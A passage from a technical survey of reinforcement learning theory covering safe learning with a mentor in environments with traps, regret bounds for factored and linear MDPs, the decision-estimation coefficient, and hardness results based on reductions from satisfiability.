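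Computation is easy by comparison, because the agent computes an optimal policy for each hypothesis once and then updates N probabilities per step. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of planning with traps, because the adviser's behaviour gives the agent information that an agent alone in the corridor can't get. But N counts the hypotheses in an explicit list, and a realistic description of what the agent doesn't know could easily stand for exponentially many hypotheses.

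### Learning from similar states

A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't treat its states as a finite list. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) allows infinitely many states. At each step, the agent may ask a mentor what they would do in the current state, and it gets the answer before acting. The aim is for both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T.

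Regret here means the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Each then continues from the states its own actions lead to, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret. However, the guarantee only requires the agent to match the mentor, so an agent with a mediocre mentor may stay mediocre, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best policy even with a mediocre adviser.

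An agent that asked for help at every step and copied every answer would have zero regret in this sense, so the difficulty is in asking less often. To make this possible, Plaut and colleagues assume that there is a distance between states and that the agent can transfer knowledge from one state to another, less reliably as the distance grows. They call this local generalisation. For example, an answer about one patient helps the agent treat a very similar patient, but it becomes a less reliable guide the more the patients differ.

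The proof starts from online learning with full feedback, a standard problem in which the agent finds out the right action after every step and its mistakes don't affect later states. Three reductions then turn an algorithm for this easy problem into one for environments with traps.

**From full feedback to occasional questions.** The agent now finds out the right action only when it asks. A standard method is to ask at randomly chosen steps and give each answer more weight, to make up for the steps without questions. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used similar ideas for one algorithm in 2005, and Plaut and colleagues extend them to any algorithm for the full-feedback problem.

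**From occasional questions to avoiding catastrophe.** Here a single mistake can be catastrophic, so a low average loss per step is not enough. The total loss over the whole run must tend to zero as T grows. The agent mostly follows the algorithm from the previous reduction, but it also asks for help whenever its state is far from the states it has experience of.

The agent needs a cut-off distance from the nearest familiar state, beyond which it asks for help. Suppose the states are points on a line of length 1, the loss from a mistake is at most the distance to the nearest familiar state, and the agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps. A cut-off of 0.1 allows a total loss of up to 100. Lowering the cut-off to 0.00001 reduces that limit to 0.01, but the agent may have to ask for help roughly 100,000 times before the whole line is familiar. If the states fill a square instead, covering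 it that finely takes about 10 billion requests, far more than the number of steps.

**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns, without modification, nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP. An agent can't meet this guarantee by always doing nothing, even though that is often safe, because the guarantee also covers situations where inaction is catastrophic, such as when a surgeon's patient is bleeding. Their proof splits regret into losses from taking worse actions than the mentor and losses from being in worse states.

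The result is a regret bound of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space. The table illustrates this bound, leaving out constants.

| Dimension n | Regret | Steps until the average loss is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 1 million |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² |

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions, for which the last column would read 10^2050. The theorem is therefore useful only if a few numbers capture everything relevant about a state. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko has exactly the same exponent. That bound is for infinite environments where the agent can always recover, so the problem isn't specific to irreversible actions.

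Plaut and colleagues emphasise that their agent starts with no prior knowledge of the environment. But it knows T and has a class of policies to optimise over and a measure of distance that reflects which states call for similar actions. In practice the distance may be the hardest of these to provide. Two photographs of a road can be nearly identical pixel by pixel but call for different actions because only one has a child in it.

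Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier regret guarantees for agents that use outside help in environments with traps, Kosoy's and one by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues from 2019. Both assume finitely many states, which lets the agent eventually ask about every state, and both avoid the exponential dependence on dimension. The bound of Maillard and colleagues includes a parameter that depends on the particular environment, while the newer bound holds for every environment that satisfies the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues also write that both earlier bounds grow linearly with the number of states. This seems to be a mistake for Kosoy's bound, because its formula doesn't contain the number of states. That number can affect the bound only indirectly, for example through t̄.

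### Starting from known safe actions

Instead of asking for help, an agent can start with knowledge about safety. Plaut and colleagues describe two versions of this in earlier work. In one, the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, so it only has to learn which of the others earn the most reward. In the other, it knows one policy that is completely safe, and it also restarts periodically.

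Fewer safe actions can be enough if the agent can use them to discover more. For example, a robot in a building with weak floors might know that the section it stands on will hold, and be able to measure the strength of neighbouring sections from there. It moves to one that is strong enough, measures again, and gradually extends the area it knows to be safe. If the robot can't measure a section from anywhere safe, it has to treat that section as a trap, even if the best route crosses it.

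This can be made precise for a list of MDPs. Suppose each hypothesis comes with a set of actions that are safe if it is true, including at least one optimal action in every state. The agent takes only actions that are in the safe set of every remaining hypothesis. It tries these actions long enough to learn their effects, rules out the hypotheses that don't fit, and can then be certain that more actions are safe. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether this process will always uncover enough safe actions for an optimal policy. Without the safe sets, deciding whether a list of hypotheses is learnable is NP-hard, as the corridor showed.

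Someone has to write down the safe sets. Kosoy argues that this is often the harder approach, because human knowledge is complex, difficult to formalise and partly intuitive. An experienced surgeon may reliably avoid fatal cuts without being able to list them.

### Does the mentor assume the problem away?

One could object that these theorems assume most of what they are supposed to prove. The agent couldn't choose safely between the two doors because nobody could tell it which one was fatal, and the theorems assume an adviser who can. Kosoy's adviser must never make a fatal choice in any state, including states that only the agent's own behaviour would lead to.

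The objection is right that the agent's knowledge of how to avoid disasters comes from the adviser. But some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and assuming an adviser is fairly modest for tasks that people already do. Human surgeons and drivers know a lot about avoiding disasters, and Plaut and colleagues have in mind a doctor who oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver in an autonomous car. The theorems show how little of the adviser's time the agent needs. Kosoy's result also holds when the adviser is far from optimal, so the agent does much more than imitate.

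The assumption that a mentor can help is less convincing where nobody has the relevant experience. Plaut and colleagues also mention AI biologists among the systems that shouldn't behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. If such a system proposes an experiment unlike any that people have done, a human mentor may be no better than the system at judging whether the experiment is safe.

Kosoy's theorem assumes that the adviser never makes a fatal mistake, but even experienced advisers make mistakes. In the example with ten hypotheses, the bound permits 5.7 million requests for help. To keep the chance of a fatal mistake below 10% over that many requests, the adviser could make at most about one fatal mistake per 57 million decisions.

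A fatal mistake by the adviser would also damage what the agent has learned, if the agent survives it. Under the true hypothesis, the adviser takes that action with probability zero. When the agent sees it happen, its posterior probability for the true hypothesis therefore drops to zero. From then on, its safety test relies entirely on false hypotheses.

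## Large environments: structure that keeps the need for data manageable

The bounds for small environments grow with the number of states, even when the agent can restart and nothing it does is fatal. A world made of n two-valued parts has 2^n states. Suppose the factory with 30 machines has one repair crew, so each day the agent repairs one machine or none. That gives 2^30 states and 31 actions. With ten-day episodes, the main term of the UCBVI bound takes about 33 trillion episodes to fall to 10% of the largest possible reward. A better guarantee has to assume some structure that lets the agent apply what it learns in one state to many others.

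### A short description is not enough

One page of text can describe the factory, but a short description does not in general mean that an agent needs little data. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows this with the password game, a version of the secret-string problem. For bandits, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy did prove something like a bound that depends on the length of the description instead of the number of states. In their result, regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which is roughly the number of bits the agent has to learn.

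In this version the state is the string typed so far, and each action adds a 0 or a 1. After n digits, a wrong string sends the agent back to the start. The right string takes it to a state with a reward of 1 per step, where it can stay indefinitely. All other states give no reward. The agent always sees the state, nothing is random, and there are no traps.

Describing the game takes n bits for the password plus a fixed text for the rules. An agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 2n steps, so the diameter is less than 2n. But an agent that doesn't know the password has to try about half of the 2^n possible passwords on average. Therefore no regret bound can be polynomial in the description length and the diameter and also grow like T^c with c below 1.

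For example, if n = 40, a bound equal to the description length times the diameter times √T would be about 3,200√T. It would guarantee the agent at least half the available reward by step 41 million. By then the agent could have tried only a million of the 1.1 trillion passwords.

The agent has only 40 bits to learn, but its first attempt supplies about 4 × 10^−11 bits on average, because a failure rules out just one password. A useful assumption must therefore ensure both that there is little to learn and that the agent's observations are informative.

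### Factored MDPs

The factory has structure that the password game lacks. Suppose each machine's condition tomorrow depends only on its own condition today, the conditions of its two neighbours, and whether the crew repairs it. Each machine then has 16 possible situations, so 480 probabilities describe the whole factory, whereas a full transition table would have 33 billion rows with a billion entries each. The usual theorems about factored MDPs such as this factory assume that the agent knows which parts influence which.

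The agent can estimate the 480 numbers separately. If each machine's probability is off by at most ε, the distribution of the whole factory's next state is off by at most 30ε, because the errors of independent parts can at most add up. To keep the total below 0.1, the agent must estimate each probability to within about 0.0033, which takes about 22,500 observations per situation. Repairs take the longest to learn about because there is only one crew. With 8 repair situations for each of 30 machines, the agent needs about 5.4 million days if the situations come up equally often.

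Errors also build up over a ten-day episode, so a good plan might need a hundred times as much data, or 54 million episodes, which is still far fewer than 33 trillion. More importantly, the number of probabilities grows in proportion to the number of machines, while the number of states doubles with each added machine.

This structure doesn't simplify planning in the same way. Because the machines share one repair crew, the value of repairing any of them depends on the condition of all the others, so the optimal values may not split into a separate part for each machine. A single sweep of ordinary value iteration would take about 3.6 × 10^19 operations, or more than 1,000 years at a billion per second. When Michael Kearns and Daphne Koller adapted the E3 algorithm to factored MDPs in 1999, they assumed that the agent had a planner.

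The password game doesn't fit this model with small tables, because whether the last digit opens the lock depends on all n digits. Adding a part to the state that records whether every digit so far is correct would keep the tables small, since this part would depend only on its previous value, the position and the latest digit. But the parts of a factored MDP are visible, so the agent would notice its first wrong digit at once, and the game would be as easy as the combination lock.

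### Linear MDPs and LSVI-UCB

Linear MDPs allow infinitely many states. For each state and action, the agent knows a list of d numbers φ(s,a), called features, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in them:

$$P_h(s'|s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added. The agent doesn't know μ_h or θ_h.

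In the case that is easiest to picture, the features are non-negative and sum to 1. They then give the probabilities that an action draws its next state from each of d unknown distributions. An action with features (0.5, 0.5) draws from either of two distributions with equal probability. An ordinary finite MDP is the special case with d = SA, where each state-action pair has its own distribution.

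Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave the first algorithm for this setting that needs only polynomially much data and computing time and no simulator. LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds) works much like UCBVI, with regression in place of counting. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step and does the following at each step h:

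1. For every earlier episode, it computes a target, which is the reward at step h plus the current estimate of the value of the state that followed.
2. It finds the weights w_h for which ⟨φ(s,a), w_h⟩ best fits these targets by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights.
3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and caps the result at H:

$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{\langle\phi(s,a),w_h\rangle+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Big\},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\text{past}}\phi\phi^{\top}.$$

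It then plays the episode, always choosing the action with the highest Q_h.

The regression works because, in a linear MDP, the reward plus the expected value of the next state is linear in φ whatever the value estimates are. The agent only needs correct averages of the value functions it uses. It never learns the transition probabilities, which could involve infinitely many unknown numbers.

The bonus equals β/√m, where m acts as an effective number of tries. Suppose the agent has drawn 99 times from the first lottery and 3 times from the second. Then Λ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, and an action with features (0.5, 0.5) has

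$$m=\frac{1}{0.25/100+0.25/4}\approx 15.$$

Even if the agent has never taken this action or seen this state, the bonus is as small as if it had tried the action about 15 times. In the finite special case, m is the number of tries plus one.

There are only d independent directions in which the agent can be uncertain, so over K episodes the square roots add up to at most about √(dK) for each step h. The proof needs β to be of order dH, which makes the regret at most of order

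$$H\cdot dH\cdot\sqrt{dK}=\sqrt{d^3H^4K},$$

ignoring logarithms. The number of states and the number of actions don't appear. β contains an extra factor of √d because, as with UCBVI, the value estimates depend on the same data. The proof here covers every value function the algorithm might produce, and describing one of those takes about d² numbers.

With d = 10 and H = 10, the bound falls to 10% of the largest possible reward after 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Later algorithms give more weight to less noisy data. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reduces the regret to order d√(H³K) for very long runs. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reaches the same rate with a computationally efficient algorithm. This rate matches the lower bound up to logarithms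 and reduces the 10 million episodes in the example to 100,000.

Treating a small environment as a linear MDP is wasteful. With S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, the dimension d is SA = 80, and even the improved bound requires 6.4 million episodes, compared with 80,000 for the main term of the UCBVI bound.

The features also have to make the transition probabilities and rewards close to linear. Jin and colleagues show that if these differ from linear ones by up to ζ, their algorithm with a modified bonus incurs extra regret of order ζdH per step, which more data does not reduce. With d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, ζdH is a tenth of the largest possible reward for a step. The password game fits the linear model only with at least 2^n features, because the same features would have to work for every possible password.

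### When only the optimal values are linear

Assuming only that the optimal action-values are linear in d known features would be more convenient. The optimal action-value Q*(s,a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Under this assumption, the agent needs only d weights per step to know the best action in every state. The assumption is enough in a bandit, because each pull gives a noisy sample of the linear function, and samples in d independent directions determine its values everywhere else.

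With more than one step, it isn't enough. Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári proved an exponential lower bound in 2021. In the version given by Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, every algorithm has expected regret of at least order

$$\min\{2^{cd},\,2^{cH},\,T\}$$

in some environment with linear Q*, where c is a positive constant and T counts episodes. The agent can't sample Q*(s,a) directly, because to do so it would have to act optimally after taking a, and it doesn't yet know how.

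The hard environments rely on the large number of nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but billions that are nearly so, with cosines of at most 0.3. In a related construction by Yuanhao Wang, Ruosong Wang and Sham Kakade, each action corresponds to one of these nearly perpendicular directions, and one action is secret. Any other action is likely to end the useful part of the episode, and its reward doesn't depend on the secret action until the last step.

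The agent can therefore discover the secret only by guessing it or by surviving until the last step. There are exponentially many possible guesses, and if half the remaining episodes end at each step, only about one in 10^15 reaches step 50. The bound has two exponential terms, one for each of these routes.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) reviews which extra assumptions make the data requirement polynomial again. V*(s) is the value of the best action in state s, "few actions" means a constant number, and "many" means more actions than features.

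| Linear in known features | Data needed with few actions | Data needed with many actions |
|---|---|---|
| only Q*, or only V* | polynomial | exponential |
| both Q* and V* | polynomial | polynomial |
| transitions and rewards | polynomial | polynomial |

Kane and colleagues let the algorithm query a simulator in any state, which is easier than learning from episodes that always begin at the start. Under a standard complexity assumption, they also prove that linear Q* and V* are not enough for a fast algorithm.

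### Bellman rank and the eluder dimension

Why does it help if V* is linear too? Bellman rank, a measure that Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced, gives an answer that also applies to nonlinear functions such as neural networks. The agent starts with a set of candidates for Q*, one of which is correct. Each candidate Q predicts that the value at one step equals the reward plus the value at the next, and its average error when the agent follows policy π is

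$$\mathcal{E}_h(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[Q_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h-\max_a Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a)\Big].$$

For each of the H steps, these errors form a table with a row for every policy and a column for every candidate. The Bellman rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows in any of these tables.

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, Olive, picks the remaining candidate that predicts the most reward and follows the policy that is best according to that candidate. If the policy earns the predicted reward, it is optimal, because the correct candidate is still in the set and predicts no more than that. Otherwise the candidate has a nonzero error at some step, and Olive discards every candidate with a nonzero error for this policy at that step.

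If the agent could measure the errors exactly, all surviving candidates would have zero error in the rows it had already used, so any row in which a survivor has a nonzero error must be linearly independent of those. With Bellman rank d, this can happen at most d times for each step, so Olive finishes after at most dH failures. With noisy data, Olive must run each policy for enough episodes to estimate the errors, but the total number of episodes remains polynomial.

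In a linear MDP, every error is the product of the average features under π and a list of d numbers that depends on Q, so the rank is at most d. If Q* and V* are both linear, each candidate consists of two lists of weights and the error is linear in both, so the rank is at most 2d. If only Q* is linear, this argument fails because of the maximum over the next actions. In the password game, with one candidate per password, the rank is 2^n − 1.

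Russo and Van Roy's eluder dimension is an alternative to rank. It is the length of the longest sequence of decisions in which each outcome is still uncertain by more than a chosen margin after the agent has seen all earlier outcomes. For linear functions, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. In 2021, Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu and Sobhan Miryoosefi introduced the Bellman-eluder dimension, which applies the same idea to the errors $\mathcal{E}_h$ and covers environments with either a low Bellman rank or a low eluder dimension.

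Most of these results assume restarts. Two essays by Kosoy extend them to continuing runs without traps. *Entropic Regret I* bounds regret in deterministic environments using the prior's entropy and a dimension of this general kind. In the password game, the entropy is only n bits, so the dimension has to be enormous. The normalised regret shrinks as √(1−γ) with restarts and as the cube root of 1−γ without them. At γ = 0.9999, these rates give 1% and 4.6%, leaving out the other factors. *Dimensional regret without resets* adapts a 2014 bound by Osband and Van Roy to continuing runs, again using dimensions in place of the numbers of states and actions.

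A low value of any of these measures is sufficient for learning from little data, but *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) points out that it isn't necessary in general. For example, suppose each decision π in a bandit is a list of d numbers and the expected reward is 1 − max(0, ⟨π,θ⟩) for an unknown θ. Foster and Rakhlin note that this bandit's eluder dimension is exponential in d, yet an agent can achieve regret that is polynomial in d and grows like √T.

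### The decision-estimation coefficient

In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which compares the regret of a decision with the information it provides. They were looking for a measure that is both necessary and sufficient for learning from a manageable amount of data.

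In each of T rounds, the agent makes a decision π, which may be a policy for a whole episode. A model M gives the probabilities of everything the agent might then observe, including a total reward between 0 and 1. Let $f^M(\pi)$ be the expected reward under M, and let $\pi_M$ be the best decision. The agent has a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible models, which contains the true one, and a current estimate $\bar M$. The DEC is

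$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\bar M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\gamma D_H^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The agent chooses a probability distribution p over decisions, and the worst model for that choice determines the result. The difference between the first two terms is regret. $D_H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, measures how different the observations would be under M and under the estimate. It is 0 if the two distributions of observations are the same and 2 if they never overlap. γ is the weight on information, not a discount factor. A model can therefore make the DEC large only if the agent's decisions have high regret under it and rarely reveal that the estimate is wrong.

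For a bandit with A arms, one can compute the DEC exactly, using the squared difference in expected reward in place of $D_H^2$. Let $\hat f(a)$ be the estimated reward of arm a. Among the models in which arm a is best, the worst one for the agent gives

$$\hat f(a)-\sum_b p(b)\hat f(b)+\frac{1}{4\gamma p(a)}-\frac{1}{4\gamma}.$$

If all the estimates are equal, the agent does best by choosing uniformly. Then p(a) = 1/A, and the DEC is (A−1)/(4γ).

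Foster and Rakhlin show that the DEC is the same when the estimates differ. The best distribution gives each arm b the probability 1/(λ + 4γΔ_b), where Δ_b is how far its estimate falls below the highest one, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two arms whose estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, the agent pulls the arm with the lower estimate 19% of the time when γ = 10 and 2.4% of the time when γ = 100.

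This leads to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round it updates its estimate with a separate learning subroutine, then draws a decision from the distribution that minimises the DEC. By definition, the regret in a round is at most the DEC plus γ times the error of the estimate. Adding up the rounds gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}\;\le\;\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\cdot T+\gamma\cdot\mathrm{Est},$$

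where dec_γ is the DEC for the worst estimate and Est is the total estimation error, which is of order log|𝓜| for a finite class. For the bandit, the best choice of γ makes this bound √((A−1)·T·Est). With ten arms, 100 possible reward levels per arm and a million rounds, log|𝓜| is 46, and the bound is about 20,000, or 2% of the largest possible reward. The best possible rate for ten arms is √(AT), about 3,200.

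E2D can also explore in ways that optimism and posterior sampling can't. Suppose a bandit has about a million arms and 20 extra actions that never earn a positive reward but each reveal one binary digit of the best arm's number. Neither UCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for bandits, nor posterior sampling ever chooses these actions, because they aren't the best choice under any hypothesis. Both algorithms have regret of order √(AT), which over a million rounds is as large as the number of rounds.

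The DEC of this problem is only of order log₂(A)/γ. Most of the time, the agent plays the arm it believes is best, and otherwise it picks one of the 20 actions at random. If it is wrong about the best arm, at least one of the 20 digits will differ from what it expects.

For lower bounds, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, replace the penalty with a limit:

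$$\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(\mathcal{M},\bar M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[D_H^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Only models that the agent could barely distinguish from the estimate now count. Taking the worst estimate (and adding it to the class), they prove that the smallest worst-case regret lies, up to logarithms, between

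$$T\cdot\mathrm{dec}^c_{\varepsilon_1}(\mathcal{M})\quad\text{and}\quad T\cdot\mathrm{dec}^c_{\varepsilon_2}(\mathcal{M}),\qquad \varepsilon_1\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}},\quad \varepsilon_2\approx\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{M}|}{T}}.$$

The lower bound holds for every algorithm, whether or not it resembles E2D.

In the password game, suppose each round is one attempt and the estimate is that no password works. Whatever distribution the agent uses, at least one password has probability at most 2^−n of being typed. If that password is the right one, the agent loses nearly all the reward, and the observations differ from the estimate by at most 2 × 2^−n on average. This difference stays within the limit until T is of order 2^n, so the agent can't do well before then. The same measure gives exponential lower bounds when only Q* is linear.

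The remaining gap between the two bounds comes from the estimation term, log|𝓜|, and can be large. In a bandit whose rewards are linear in d features, the DEC is of order d/γ, which gives a lower bound of √(dT). For a fine grid of parameters, log|𝓜| is roughly d, so the upper bound is about d√T. With many actions the true rate is d√T, so with 100 features the DEC's lower bound is too low by a factor of ten.

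## Problems with enough data but no fast algorithm

The DEC determines roughly how many interactions an agent needs, but it doesn't bound the computation required. In every round, E2D has to optimise over all decisions and models, and Olive has to search all its remaining candidates. Nobody knows how to do either quickly in general. Faster algorithms may exist, or the problems themselves may be computationally hard.

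At least one of these problems really is hard. When both Q* and V* are linear in d known features, polynomially many samples are enough to find a good policy. But Kane and colleagues showed that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find one in time polynomial in d, even with deterministic transitions and only two actions. This difference between the data and the computation needed is called a computational-statistical gap. Statisticians already knew of such gaps, but Kane and colleagues believe theirs was the first in reinforcement learning with linear features.

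### Turning a formula into an environment

The proof starts from UNIQUE-3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which each clause has three literals and at most one assignment satisfies all the clauses. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1985 that, even with this guarantee, a fast randomised algorithm for the problem would imply NP = RP.

For example, take three variables and these four clauses:

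1. x or y or z
2. not-x or y or z
3. x or not-y or z
4. not-z (repeated three times to fill the clause)

The only solution is to make x and y true and z false. Kane and colleagues turn such a list into an environment where the agent searches for the solution by changing one variable at a time.

A state consists of the current setting of the variables and the number of steps taken. The agent starts with every variable false. Its three actions flip the three variables in the first clause that the current setting violates. At the start that is clause 1, so the agent can flip x, y or z. If it flips x, the new setting violates clause 2, and flipping y then solves the problem. If it flips z instead, the new setting violates only clause 4, and all three actions flip z back.

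At least one action always brings the agent closer to the solution. The solution satisfies the violated clause, so it must differ from the current setting in at least one of that clause's variables.

The episode ends when the agent reaches the solution or has taken H steps. Only then can it receive a reward, which is 1 with probability

$$g=\Big(1-\frac{l+D}{H+v}\Big)^r$$

and 0 otherwise. Here l is the number of steps taken, D is the number of variables that still differ from the solution, and v is the number of variables. The exponent r is a whole number chosen for the proof, and H = v^r. With v = 3 and r = 2, the agent has 9 steps.

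| What the agent does | Steps | Variables still wrong | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| flips x, then y | 2 | 0 | 0.694 |
| flips z, z, x, y | 4 | 0 | 0.444 |
| never finds the solution | 9 | 1 or 3 | 0.028 or 0 |

### Why the values are linear

The best policy always flips a variable that is wrong. Each such flip raises l by one and lowers D by one, so l + D stays the same until the agent reaches the solution or runs out of steps. No policy can reduce l + D, because one step corrects at most one variable. The optimal value of every state is therefore g.

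Now write 1 for true and −1 for false, and let w be the current setting and w* the solution. Then D = (v − ⟨w,w*⟩)/2, and in the example

$$g=\Big(\frac{21-2l+\langle w,w^*\rangle}{24}\Big)^2.$$

Multiplying this out gives seven terms: a constant, one term for each variable and one for each pair of variables. Each term is a feature, which depends only on the state and which the agent can see, multiplied by an unknown weight, which depends only on the solution. Here the constant has weight 1, the variables have the solution's values (1, 1, −1) as weights, and the pairs have the products of those values (1, −1, −1).

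In general, there are at most 2v^r features. The action-values are also linear, because each action leads to a single next state and gives no immediate reward.

### Why data is cheap and computing is not

An agent with unlimited computing time needs few interactions here. It can pick any setting that satisfies all the clauses it has seen and move towards this target by flipping only the variables that differ from it. Either it reaches the solution, or it comes to a clause that the target violates. That clause must be new, so this can happen at most once per clause. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the agent fails at most 400 times, after at most 100 steps each time. But it has to solve a satisfiability problem to pick each target.

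To prove that no fast learner exists, Kane and colleagues show how to use one to solve UNIQUE-3-SAT:

1. Write a simulator of the environment. The transitions and features are easy to compute from the clauses and the current setting.
2. Let the simulator give the correct reward when the learner reaches the solution, but always 0 when it runs out of steps. The correct chance of a reward in the second case depends on D, which nobody can compute without knowing the solution.
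3. Run the learner in this simulator. Its policy amounts to a list of flips, so carry them out and check the final setting against the clauses.

The false zeros in step 2 make almost no difference to a fast learner. For a learner that runs in time proportional to d, the proof sets r = 8, which allows v^16 operations. The true chance of a reward after H steps is at most v^−56, so with 10 variables, the chance that the learner would ever have seen such a reward is below 10^−40. For a learner that takes time d^q, the proof sets r = 8q.

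For large v, the best policy earns nearly 1, and a policy that misses the solution earns almost nothing. Any policy within 1/4 of the best must therefore end at the solution. In the small example, such a policy must earn more than 0.444, and only the two-step solutions do. If the clauses have no solution, the check in step 3 fails and the answer is no.

The argument depends on random rewards. If the environment gave a reward of g instead of a reward of 1 with probability g, an agent that reached the step limit could calculate from its reward how many variables were wrong. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) note in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that with deterministic rewards the problem can be solved in time proportional to dH.

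### From polynomial to exponential time

The assumption NP ≠ RP rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but an algorithm that takes d^(log d) steps could still exist. Stronger lower bounds need a stronger assumption. The randomised exponential time hypothesis (rETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, no randomised algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv).

Under rETH, the environment above gives a lower bound of roughly d^(log d/log log d), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The weak point is the reward for running out of steps, which has probability about d^−r. A learner that plays long enough will receive some of these rewards and may be able to use them to find the solution.

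In 2023, Kane and colleagues fixed this by dividing the search into rounds. In each round, the agent goes through the variables and decides which to flip. The chance of a reward is a product with one factor per round, and each factor falls almost exponentially with the number of flips in that round. Some flips are compulsory, so an agent still searching after many rounds has an exponentially small chance of a reward. The best policy can correct every variable within about one round, so only one or two factors depend on the solution, and the values remain linear in a manageable number of features.

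Under rETH, the time needed is then at least exponential in the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. The best known algorithms take time exponential in the smaller of d and √H. If d = H = 10,000 and we ignore constants, the lower bound is e^10, or about 22,000 operations, and the upper bound is e^100, or about 10^43. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a problem of this size is easy. A second theorem raises the lower bound to almost e^√H, but only when d is at least H^(log H).

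### When some policies have linear values

In these environments, only the optimal values have to be linear. The values of other policies needn't follow any simple pattern, so a learner can't use them to estimate the weights. Learning might be easier if more policies had linear values.

Let q^π(s,a) be the agent's expected reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. An environment is q^π-realizable if these values are linear in the known features for every policy π. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies a weaker condition, which requires linearity only for the policies in a given set Π. The agent has to come within ε of the best policy in Π.

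In Karimi and Tan's hard environment, the agent sets n variables one at a time, and its reward at the end is the fraction of clauses that are true. Each policy in Π gives every variable a fixed value, regardless of the agent's earlier actions. Their example has the clauses "x or not-y or z" and "not-x or y or not-z". Setting x to true makes the first clause true and reduces the second to "y or not-z". A policy that then sets y to false and z to true makes the second clause false and earns 1/2.

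The features count the clauses that are already true and the clauses that reduce to each possible remainder. The policy determines which remainders will become true, which gives the weights. Since there are only about n³ possible remainders, the number of features is polynomial.

Finding a policy close to the best in Π means making nearly as many clauses true as possible, which is NP-hard by Håstad's theorem. Karimi and Tan conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves ε ≤ 0.05 unless P = NP. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities based on the actions' scores, they use rETH to show that even randomised algorithms need time exponential in roughly d^(1/3) when ε is small enough.

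Karimi and Tan's first result shows that linear values for exponentially many policies can't replace a linear Q*. They present it as evidence that the problem stays hard when other policies have linear values as well as the optimal one. That overstates the result, because Π doesn't generally contain a policy that is optimal from every state. In their example, z has to be false if x is true and y is false, but true if x is false and y is true. Every policy in Π gives z the same value in both cases. The rewards and transitions are also deterministic, so if Q* were always linear in these features, the fast method for deterministic rewards would apply.

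### Problems that turned out to be tractable

Linear Bellman completeness is a stronger assumption than linear Q*. It requires that whenever an estimate of the next step's values is linear in the features, one step of value iteration produces an estimate that is also linear in the features. The assumption holds in every linear MDP and in the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory.

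A few years ago this looked like another computational-statistical gap. Polynomially many samples were enough, but the algorithms that needed so few had to solve intractable optimisation problems. LSVI-UCB is fast, but it doesn't work here because its exploration bonus isn't linear, and the assumption doesn't cover value estimates that include such a bonus.

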